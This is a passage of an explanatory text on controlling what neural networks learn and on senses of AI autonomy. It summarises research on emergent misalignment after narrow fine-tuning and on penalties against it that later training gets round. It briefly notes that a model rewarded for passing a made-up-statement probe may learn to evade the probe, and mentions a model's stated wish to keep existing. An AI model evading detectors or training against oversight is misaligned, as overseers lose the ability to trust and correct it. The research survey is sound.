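where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowing whether a digit is a 4 gives about 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to tell odd from even. If the unit's value gives more than that, it is leaking. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and to correct. One remedy is to round each value to yes or no before f receives it, but the model can then use only what the list of concepts can express.

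### Deciding where a network learns something

In gradient routing, people choose which parts of a network each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by adding one factor to backpropagation. For a hidden unit i that feeds units j, the procedure now computes

δᵢ = slopeᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ δⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the connecting weight. People choose α for each kind of example, usually as 1 or 0, and a 0 stops the error from travelling back along that connection. The forward pass and the loss function stay the same.

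One of their networks compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first sixteen numbers and 5 to 9 to the last sixteen, and penalized the numbers' absolute values. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on only the last sixteen numbers. It reproduced the digits 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same picture for all the digits 0 to 4.

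In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates for the word "California" to a single internal value in each of thirteen layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that value also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although only the updates for "California" had been routed. They call this absorption. When one part of the network learns some of a topic, it also reduces the errors on related text, so training is less likely to build the same ability elsewhere.

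Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers routed stories about forests and trees to extra hidden units, then deleted those units. When only some of these stories were labelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

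In the largest test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words and word pieces connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so at first the general damage was greater than the intended damage. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on web pages and retrained it on two of the biology texts. This left a small effect, mostly on biology. The loss stayed 0.18 higher on biology, where the model gave the correct next token about 17 per cent less probability than before, and 0.03 higher on web pages, where it gave about 3 per cent less.

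They also trained a program to walk to a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost, but the scorer could tell which of the two it had reached only on some squares. A program trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and to seek out nearby ghosts on the others. With gradient routing, checked diamond results updated one sub-network and checked ghost results updated another, and the researchers then used only the diamond sub-network. It did as well with 5 per cent of squares checked as the other methods did with 30 per cent.

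### Allowing only a few connections

Gradient routing determines where an ability forms, but the computation there can be as hard to follow as in any other network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of nonzero weights throughout the network so that people could read whatever formed. They trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and after each update a program set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. The program gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

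To test how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each one. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it had only nine connections. One hidden unit responded to any opening quotation mark, another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copied the second unit's value to the end of the text.

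The researchers could also predict mistakes by reading a circuit. Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average 0.02, so a long list should make the model close one bracket when it needs two. It did, and long lists also misled ordinary networks of similar ability.

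*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This gives people much more power to foresee errors and inspect their causes. But Gao and colleagues chose only the number of connections, and training produced the unit for quotation marks.

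A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as an ordinary model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type.

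### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Other methods act on directions in the internal values of an existing model. A direction is a fixed pattern across the values in a layer, which can be present more or less strongly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used the term "persona vectors" for directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. An engineer can subtract a persona vector while the model is writing. Another method, called preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

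The removal firm's model can show why adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning might prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the model predicts 4 hours for a job, and the firm fine-tunes it on records from a bad month, when the same job took 6. If a program adds 2 hours to every prediction during fine-tuning, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change. When the program stops adding the 2 hours, the model predicts 4 again.

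According to Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the case for preventative steering had rested on capability tests, in which models kept their scores on a broad knowledge exam. Tang and colleagues added safety tests on three models and found that the method also changed the models' refusals, by an amount that depended on the trait. An engineer who wants only to reduce a model's sycophancy may therefore also change its refusals.

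Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions while the model learns. If h is the list of internal values and u is a direction of length 1, the program replaces h with

h − (u · h)u

For example, if h is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2 and the new values are (0.8, −0.6), which have no component in the direction of u.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this kind of removal against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. To find the directions, he gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, then compared the model's internal values. Removing the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers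 from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing the directions he had found also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf tested only one model.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) separated the two. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 20 features from tens of thousands in three steps.

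1. They compared a model with a copy that fine-tuning had misaligned, and listed the features whose activity had changed most.
2. They kept features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and the misaligned copy behave better when reversed.
3. They ranked these by how much they changed the model's behaviour before its answers became incoherent.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

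ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activity of feature k and zₖ⁰ is its activity in the original model on the same text. (For features that had become weaker in the misaligned copy, the difference is the other way round.) The penalty is zero unless a feature moves past its original level in the harmful direction.

The training data taught a model with 8 billion weights to give bad financial advice. Without the penalty, 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this share to 21 per cent. Setting λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment to 3 per cent with hardly any loss of coherence. In each case, the model still learned to give the bad financial advice. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on six other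 subjects, penalising the same 20 features with λ at 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by about 4 per cent. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, the penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering.

### Editing a finished model

An engineer can also change a fact in a finished model by calculating new weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a table of weights W as a memory in which one pattern of values, the key k, retrieves another. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the key represents the Space Needle. The simplest edit that makes k retrieve a new pattern v is

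W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The removal firm's weights of (0.6, 1.2) predict 3 hours for one flight and two rooms. To raise that prediction to 5 hours, the formula adds (0.4, 0.8) to the weights, giving (1, 2). But this also raises the prediction for three flights and one room from 3 to 5 hours, because the two jobs' keys overlap. Large networks have room for keys that overlap much less. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that edits in the middle layers carried over to other wordings of the same fact and stayed specific to its subject. ROME did about as well as other editing methods on a standard test.

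Of all these methods, editing comes closest to setting a value, the most direct of the five kinds of control, although the engineer chooses the new fact and a formula computes the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not prove that the engineer has found where the model stores the fact. Nor does it show that the edited place was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger.

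Researchers often locate a fact by activation patching, in which they copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see which of them change the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) summarises a finding by Hase and colleagues that the places researchers find by patching are not necessarily those where edits work best. A successful edit therefore gives people control over an answer without showing that they understand how the model produced it.

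### Whether training can get around the choice

Controlling a few directions may be enough if they determine the behaviour that people care about. Penalising 20 well-chosen features nearly eliminated a broad change in behaviour, while penalising random ones did not. That all these methods leave thousands of directions free is therefore a weak objection on its own, just as the number of possible weight settings exaggerates how much people leave open.

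A more serious problem is that training can restore what people have blocked. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned for more passes through the data, with the penalty still in place, misaligned answers gradually returned, even at high values of λ. Freezing the later layers did not stop this. The misalignment disappeared again when they replaced the values at the penalised layer with the original model's as the model generated each token, so the cause was already present at that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. Most likely, the earlier layers had learned to produce a similar signal through unpenalised features.

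Nadaf edited weights after fine-tuning, but none of his three edits removed the tendency to misbehave. In one case, about 97 per cent of the internal pattern formed again within the directions he had cleared.

Leakage in concept bottlenecks resembles the return of misalignment under a penalty. In both cases, training still lowers the loss by using something that people meant to exclude, because the restriction doesn't fully block it. Rounding a concept to yes or no prevents its exact value from carrying extra information, and a weight held at zero can't carry any information. These strict limits are harder to get around than a penalty, but they reduce accuracy more or require more computing. People can therefore choose some properties of a mechanism, but longer training may undo a choice enforced only with a penalty.

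Companies have begun to build on this research despite the problem. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting networks, wants to work out what a model would learn from each piece of data and intervene in training to change it. The company calls this *intentional design*, and warns that if a concept is blocked through only one feature, the model will eventually find a new way to express it. Its first demonstration used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to detect made-up statements and supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

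Another risk is that a model rewarded for passing a detector may learn to evade it and keep making things up. A participant in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* raised the more general worry that training on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire acknowledged that their methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

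Guide Labs takes the other approach and builds interpretability in from the beginning. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026) presents the company's Steerling-8B as the first large language model designed this way. Adebayo is the company's chief executive, and the claim needs independent testing. Even Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model has less than a thirtieth as many weights as Beam, so these experiments don't establish how well such control would work at Beam's size, or how long it would last in a far longer training run.

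## What autonomy means for a machine

The people who build a network determine some of its workings and leave the rest to training. Whether this makes the network autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means, and writers on AI use the word in several ways. Some mean only that a machine works without help. Others require it to learn from experience, to be able to change its own rules, or to act on aims it can endorse. A machine can be autonomous in one sense and not in another, and some senses don't depend on whether people or training set the weights.

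### Working without help

A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human help while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, use this example to show that the absence of human intervention isn't enough for autonomy. The programmer fixed every step when writing the code, so nothing is left to decide when the program runs.

Johnson and Verdicchio contrast it with a software agent that buys shares in the best company available. Its designers have fully coded the criteria for "best", but two companies may tie. One version of the agent asks its user to choose, while another breaks the tie itself, perhaps by taking the older company or generating a random number. Both versions respond to market data that arrive while they run, but only the first needs a person. Johnson and Verdicchio call an artefact autonomous when its course of action takes shape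 at run time, based on conditions in its environment and without human intervention.

This run-time autonomy comes in degrees. If a garden sprinkler runs on a timer, its owners must switch it off after heavy rain. With a moisture sensor, they don't have to. A robot that visits every garden in the area and fetches its own water has even more autonomy, because it can do more without help.

A machine can be autonomous without learning. The trading agent learns nothing, and a rule as crude as alphabetical order is enough to make it independent of its user. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that learning can seem to expand a machine's autonomy by adding new patterns of behaviour, but they argue that a program always stays within the bounds set by its code and hardware. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from an AI textbook, similarly defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without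 human intervention, and a semi-autonomous agent as one with a human in the loop.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades this kind of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest of its five levels, the user is an operator who plans everything and calls on the agent for support. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. Developers can place the same model at any level by changing when it must consult its user, so a very capable agent may have little autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise lists autonomy and learning as separate properties.

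### Relying on its own experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning (quoted in Schuster 2024, *Abstaining Machine Learning*). By this measure, the trading agent has little autonomy. It perceives the market, but its designers supplied all the knowledge it uses to choose a company.

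The test is hard to apply to a network that finished learning before anyone used it. An image classifier, for example, learns from photographs that engineers collected, rather than from pictures it came across in its own work. Every trained network has some autonomy in this sense if training counts as its experience, but a classifier with fixed weights has none if only experience in use counts, because nothing it sees changes how it treats the next picture. The definition is a much better fit for a machine that learns as it acts.

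Schuster applies the idea to a single ability, declining to answer. Drawing on the literature, she requires that programmers have not hard-coded the whole path from input to output and that the system has learned some of it. She cites Johnson and Verdicchio in support, although their trading agent meets neither requirement. They ask whether the designer fixed the course of action in advance, and a fully coded rule can leave the action undecided until the data arrive.

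Suppose a classifier identifies breeds of dog and may reply "I abstain". Schuster distinguishes two ways of building this.

- An attached refusal rule is separate from the predictor. In the commonest form, the network picks a breed and gives its certainty, and a few lines of code withhold the answer if the certainty is below a threshold, say 70 per cent.
- A merged refusal rule makes "I abstain" one of the network's own outputs. People can label blurry photographs "abstain" in the training data, or make abstaining cost less than a wrong answer, and training then connects features of the picture with refusal.

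Schuster concludes that a merged system is as autonomous in abstaining as it is in predicting, and that an attached system usually isn't. She claims only that a merged system meets a minimum condition for autonomy, not that it is fully autonomous.

The two designs can amount to the same rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer, and the network's best guess has a probability p of being right, then the average penalty for guessing is 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has the lower penalty whenever p is below 0.7. A merged network that minimised the average penalty perfectly would refuse the same pictures as an attached rule with a threshold of 70 per cent, provided the attached network's certainties were accurate. The engineer who chose the 0.3 penalty controls how readily the classifier refuses just as much as one who set the 70 per cent threshold.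 In the attached version, the certainties already come from learned weights. Schuster has found a real difference in how the programs work, but it seems too small to make one autonomous and not the other.

Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, define autonomy much as Russell and Norvig do and add that an autonomous agent "can always say 'no'". The classifier with a hand-coded threshold can reject a picture, but its designers decided in advance which pictures it would reject, and the notes treat this as a lack of autonomy.

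### Changing its own rules

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate autonomy from adaptability, which other writers combine. They call a system autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules that govern how its state changes. A thermostat that uses its own clock to lower the target temperature at night is autonomous in this sense, but it isn't adaptable because it can't change the rule it follows. Floridi and Sanders require an agent to have both abilities and to respond to stimuli, but they don't require free will or mental states, even for a moral agent.

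Adaptability requires learning, at least in the broad sense that the system can change how it responds. But whether a system counts as adaptable depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer uses to describe it. For example, a lift controller might decide which car to send to each floor and update its weights after every trip. To an observer who sees only calls and cars, the controller changes its rules, because the same call may bring a different car next month. An engineer who includes the weights in the description treats them as part of the controller's state and sees a single fixed rule for updating that state, which the controller can't change.

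### Who may change a decision

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) divides a system's decisions into five levels. The top level (L0) is for the system's purpose, and the four below it (L1 to L4) are within the system itself. Each decision creates the options for the level below.

| Level | What gets decided there | Example from the removal firm |
|---|---|---|
| L0, purpose | What the system is for, and what counts as correct | Give customers estimates they can rely on |
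| L1, design | The components, inputs, objective and fixed limits | Use flights and rooms but not pianos |
| L2, implementation | The program that does the job | A weighted sum, when it could have been a decision tree |
| L3, policy | Settings within that program, including trained weights | (0.6, 1.2) |
| L4, run time | A single use of the current policy | 3 hours for this job |

At any of these levels, Tan distinguishes occupancy (who or what makes a decision) from revision authority (who may change how it is made), and does not count occupancy alone as autonomy. The removal firm's model occupies L4 because it produces each estimate, but it has no revision authority because it can't adjust its weights, replace the weighted sum or add an input for pianos.

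Tan grades systems by the highest level that an AI can revise without human help, though people decide the purpose at every grade. A self-tuning system changes its own settings or weights (L3), and a self-rewriting system replaces its own program (L2). A self-architecting system, which Tan considers aspirational, would change its own design (L1). L4 is a single estimate, and it has no grade because there is nothing left to revise once the model has produced it.

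What starts a revision also matters. Tan calls a system only weakly self-rewriting if a coding agent rewrites the program whenever an engineer asks. A fully self-rewriting system must detect for itself that tuning no longer works. Tan's definition of an "AI-native" system also requires tests for each new version and a proven fallback that involves no AI. Self-tuning systems can't detect when tuning has stopped working. If most of the removal firm's customers began to own pianos, a self-tuning version of the firm's model could adjust its two weights every day without ever adding a third for pianos.

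Revision authority does not always involve learning. A training loop that keeps running is one form of self-tuning, but a self-rewriting system can replace a program without changing any weights. The levels also depend partly on convention, as Tan acknowledges. A refusal threshold of 70 per cent belongs to L3 if it is stored in a settings file and to L2 if changing it requires editing the code.

By Tan's definition, a deployed driverless car has no autonomy, even with no one at the wheel, because it runs a driving policy with fixed weights and revises nothing. Tan locates the autonomy in the loop around the fleet, which collects reports from the road, produces a new version of the policy, tests it in simulation and sends it to the cars. Tan grades that loop as self-rewriting, but by Tan's own definition the grade applies only if an AI, rather than the company's engineers, does the rewriting.

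Tan's definition of autonomy suits people who maintain large computer systems, because they care most about who keeps the system working as conditions change. A passenger or a road-safety regulator has good reason to care more about run-time autonomy. But the distinction between making a decision and being allowed to change how it is made is useful whichever one we call autonomy.

### Governing oneself

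When philosophers call a person autonomous, they usually mean that the person governs their own conduct. The modern idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held in 1785 that an autonomous will gives itself the law it follows. To illustrate Kant's point, Johnson and Verdicchio compare leaves that turn towards the sun with a person who keeps a promise. The leaves behave according to laws of nature, while the person acts on an idea of what a law requires and could have chosen otherwise.

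Later philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, set aside Kant's moral law and asked whether people endorse the desires they act on. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts without help and on his own desire, but he isn't governing himself.

This definition requires the ability to examine one's aims and accept or reject them, whether or not one learned from data. People can do this with values they learned from their parents. A thermostat has a target, but it cannot consider whether 19 degrees is worth aiming for.

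Language models are a harder case because they can write at length about which aims are worth having. Such writing is weak evidence of self-government, since a model trained on human text can produce it by imitation. For example, Grosse and colleagues traced one model's stated wish to go on existing largely to similar passages in its training data.

Johnson and Verdicchio think much of the public's fear of autonomous machines comes from how people understand the word. When engineers call a robot autonomous, they mean that it works without help, but people who don't know how computers work picture something with free will and interests of its own.

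### What the law means by autonomy

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy to help define which systems it covers. Article 3(1), reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes autonomy as some independence of action from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) rely on the recital for this part of the definition.

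The legal sense is therefore close to run-time autonomy but less demanding, since it doesn't require the course of action to depend on the environment. The prime-number printer might satisfy it, but would still fall outside the Act because the printer has no input from which to infer anything.

Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which Recital 12 describes as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. Because this ability is optional, a network with fixed weights can be an AI system. A system also does not need to have learned before deployment, because the recital includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded. It excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, such as an ordinary thermostat.

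The OECD's very similar definition notes that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. Lassiter and Bent cite it for the view that autonomy is the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance.

Lawyers can't rely on the EU's definition to settle every case. The Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that the guidelines are not binding and will change with experience. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary, calls the definition opaque and argues that the guidelines make it even less clear.

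### Five machines compared

The table applies each sense to five machines, including both versions of the classifier that can refuse. The thermostat is a simple one that follows a rule its makers wrote. The legal column shows only whether a machine has autonomy as Recital 12 explains it, not whether the Act covers the machine.

| Machine | Run-time autonomy | Relies on its own experience | Can change its own rules | Revision authority | Governs itself | Autonomy in the EU sense |
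|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, over one switch | No | No | None | No | Yes, a little |
| Lift controller that keeps learning | Yes, over the lifts | Yes | Yes, for sending cars | Over its weights | No | Yes |
| Image classifier with fixed weights | Yes, over its labels | Only if training counts | No | None | No | Yes, a little |
| Language-model agent with fixed weights | Yes, over a wide range of actions | In part: what it finds during a task, and training if that counts | Not its weights, but saved notes can change what it does later | None over its weights | No good evidence | Yes |
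| Classifier with a hand-coded refusal rule | Yes, over labels and refusals | For labels, if training counts; hardly for refusals | No | None | No | Yes, a little |
| Classifier with a learned refusal rule | Yes, over labels and refusals | For both, if training counts | No | None | No | Yes, a little |
| **Is learning required?** | No | Yes | Yes, in a broad sense | Not always | No | No |

These machines can't be ranked on a single scale. The language-model agent has more run-time autonomy because it can search the web, write programs and operate other software, while the lift controller can only move lifts up and down. But the lift controller has more revision authority because it changes its own weights, which the agent doesn't do.

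An agent may also have authority over other systems that it lacks over itself. A company could allow an agent to monitor its delivery-scheduling program, rewrite it when deliveries run late, test the new version and put it into use. The agent would then have revision authority over the scheduling system at L2. Authority to change the agent's own weights would remain with the laboratory that trained it, although AI systems have begun to take part in making such changes.

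Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to find and repair the faults in a large program, then leaves it alone for six hours. The agent reads files, forms a plan, runs tests and abandons repairs that fail. At 50 tokens a second, it would generate 1.08 million tokens, each from a forward pass through its weights. What it reads and writes affects its later steps, and any notes it saves may affect its next task. But its weights stay the same throughout the six hours unless someone has given it access to them and the means to train them.

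## Deep learning compared with other methods

Other methods of building AI systems divide the work between people and programs differently from deep learning. A comparison needs to cover whether people or programs determine at least five things: the rules for particular cases, the features, the form of the model, the numbers in it, and any changes after release. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, ranked the methods of the time in a single order, in which the programmer loses a little more control at each step. But a method can leave one of the five to a program and the other four to people, so probably no single order is right.

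### Methods that leave the features to people

An expert system applies rules that people have written, often after interviewing specialists. The removal firm might write "if the customer has a piano, send four people" and "if a job needs four people and has more than two flights, send the large van". For a piano three flights up, the program combines these rules and sends the large van, although nobody wrote a rule for that exact job. People supply the rules, the features and the numbers. According to Matthias, they give up control only over the order of execution, because the program searches for rules that apply instead of running commands from top to bottom.

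A linear model on hand-made features, such as the firm's regression on flights and rooms, leaves only the numbers to training.

Decision trees leave more to the program. Suppose the firm has four records: jobs with no stairs took 1 hour for one room and 3 hours for four rooms, while jobs with three flights took 5 hours for one room and 7 hours for four. If the firm gave every job the same estimate, the best choice would be 4 hours, with squared errors adding up to 20. Splitting the jobs by stairs gives averages of 2 and 6 hours and cuts the total error to 4. Splitting them by rooms gives averages of 3 and 5 hours and leaves an error of 16. The program therefore splits by stairs first, then repeats the calculation within each group. People chose the two features and limited each split to one feature, but the program built the tree's structure itself by finding the splits, their order and the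 estimates. Anyone can still read the resulting tree.

A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each grown on a random selection of the records and features. Each tree is as easy to read as a decision tree used alone, but 500 trees with 1,000 end points each have half a million end points, more than anyone could take in.

Kernel methods predict by comparing a new case x with every training case:

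f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

People choose the kernel k, a formula for similarity, and training sets one number α for each record. Choosing a kernel also means choosing features, even if nobody lists them. One common kernel multiplies two jobs' flights together and their rooms together, adds the two products and squares the sum. For a job with one flight and two rooms and another with three flights and one room, this gives (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)² = 25. The firm would get the same number by giving each job the features flights², rooms² and √2 × flights × rooms, multiplying the two jobs' values for each feature and adding the results, which gives 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many features. A kernel model can therefore fit very complicated patterns, but its features are fixed before training starts, whereas a deep network's features change during training.

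A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The firm might draw an arrow from rain to lateness. Suppose its records show that it rains on 30 per cent of working days, and that 50 per cent of jobs finish late on rainy days and 10 per cent on dry days. If the firm does the same number of jobs every day, 22 per cent of jobs finish late (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1). If a job finished late, the probability that it rained that day is 0.15/0.22, or about 68 per cent. Every number has a meaning that a person defined, whether it came from records or from an expert's guess. A program can also choose the arrows. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams without loops, and people who leave the choice to a program decide little more than the variables and how to score a diagram.

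### Evolution, rewards and prompts

Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. In Matthias's example, the task is to get through a maze, and each candidate solution is a string of symbols for turns, such as left, right, right. The program starts with random strings, discards those that keep hitting walls, and splices successful ones together to make the next generation. People decide what the symbols mean and what counts as success.

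Genetic programming applies the same procedure to programs. The removal firm could allow any expression that combines flights, rooms and the number 1 by adding and multiplying. There are 216 ways to write such an expression with three items and about 147 billion with ten, though many are equivalent. The search might produce flights × rooms + 1, which nobody proposed. People choose the building blocks, the test of success and usually a limit on length.

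Reinforcement learning is a way of getting feedback and can train many forms of model, including a plain table. Matthias describes an office tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts, where a week-long conference on floor 34 changes the traffic. Suppose the table's entry for keeping an idle lift at floor 34 is an average wait of 30 seconds, and the next wait is 10 seconds. With a step size of 0.1, the entry becomes 30 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 28. After the conference, longer waits raise it again. Engineers can read every entry in such a table. But 16 lifts can stand at 90 floors in about 1.9 × 10³¹ ways, too many for a table to have an entry for each, so engineers use a neural network to estimate the values instead.

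Language models can adapt without any change to their weights. A user can list five past jobs and how long each took, then get an estimate for a sixth that follows the same pattern. Garg and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers trained for this kind of task could do about as well as least squares on new linear rules shown only through examples in the prompt. The user supplies the examples after the model's release, and their effect normally ends with the conversation.

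The table gives the usual division of labour, though most of these methods have variants.

| Method | Rules for particular cases | Features | Form of the model | Numbers | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | People | People | People | People | When people edit the rules |
| Linear model | None; one weighted sum covers every case | People | People | Training | When people retrain it |
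| Decision tree or forest | Training | People | People choose trees; training grows them | Training | When people retrain it |
| Kernel method | None; it compares each case with past ones | People, by choosing the kernel | People | Training | When people retrain it |
| Bayesian network | None; the probabilities cover every case | People name the variables | People or a program draw the arrows | Experts or records | New evidence changes its conclusions, but not its tables |
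| Genetic algorithm | Search, if the string encodes rules | People define the symbols | People | Search | Usually none |
| Genetic programming | Search | Search, from building blocks that people choose | Search | Search | Usually none |
| Reinforcement learning | Training, from rewards | People or training, depending on the model | People | Training | Can continue during use |
| Deep network | Training, within the weights | Training, from inputs that people choose | People | Training | When people retrain it |
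| Language model with a prompt | Users can state them | Training, before release | People | Training, before release | Each prompt changes the behaviour but not the weights |

### Matthias's order of lost control

Matthias ordered the methods as part of an argument about who is responsible for what learning machines do. In his account, the designer passes some control to the machine and its surroundings at each step.

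1. In ordinary procedural code, the programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct each one. Every error is the programmer's.
2. In an expert system, the programmer no longer determines the order in which rules run, but can still check and correct the rules.
3. In a neural network, a table of weights replaces the rules, and people can find out what the network has learned only by trying inputs and observing the outputs.
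4. In reinforcement learning, the system also keeps learning while it works. Nobody can fully check what it knows, because that keeps changing, and some mistakes are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.
5. In genetic programming, a search writes the program. The designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture, and the designer of a genetic algorithm still chooses the symbols, but Matthias thinks that here people lose "even this minimal amount of control".
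6. A mobile agent, such as a robot or a program that roams the internet, works where its maker can't watch it. The maker may learn of a fault too late to step in.

Genetic programming gives people less say over a program's structure than a neural network does. The engineers of Beam, a neural network, decided that it would have 52 layers, and training could not add another. A genetic search can produce a program of almost any shape, though people still choose its building blocks, much as the designer of a genetic algorithm chooses the symbols. The resulting program may also be easier to understand and correct than a network. A short formula such as flights × rooms + 1 is easy to read, but evolved programs often accumulate useless code that makes them hard to follow.

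Matthias's claim that people can't read learned weights was too strong even in 2004, because Rumelhart and colleagues had explained the weights of their symmetry network in 1986. Since then, Nanda and colleagues have worked out how a network adds, and Gao and colleagues have traced how a sparse one closes quotation marks. Nobody can read all of a large language model in this way, but researchers are no longer limited to trying inputs and observing the outputs.

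The first step has problems too, since programmers can't always correct ordinary code safely, as with the tax program of twenty million lines.

Reinforcement learning can stop before release, as Beam's did, and engineers can then test a frozen copy for as long as they like. Mobility involves a different loss of control. Matthias opens his paper with a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The vehicle learns nothing, and its makers may have written every line of its code, but nobody could have intervened in time.

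Matthias's steps therefore do change what people control, but in different ways. Some change who or what determines the structure, and others change whether people can read the result, whether learning continues, or whether anyone can intervene. A change in one of these does not guarantee a similar change in another.

### Checkers and chess with hand-made features

Board games are useful for comparing methods on similar tasks because researchers have tried nearly every method on them and can measure the results in wins. The comparison is still imperfect, since the games differ and computers have become much faster.

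In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play the game. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of terms, such as measures of how the pieces were arranged. Samuel supplied 38 terms. The program used 16 at a time, set their signs and weights, and kept the other 22 in reserve.

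The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position earlier with a score it calculated by looking ahead after its next move. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so it shifted towards giving more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour. After each move, it also marked the least useful term. A term with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the next one in line replaced it. After 13 or 14 games in a second series, the program detected that many of the terms had started with the wrong sign.

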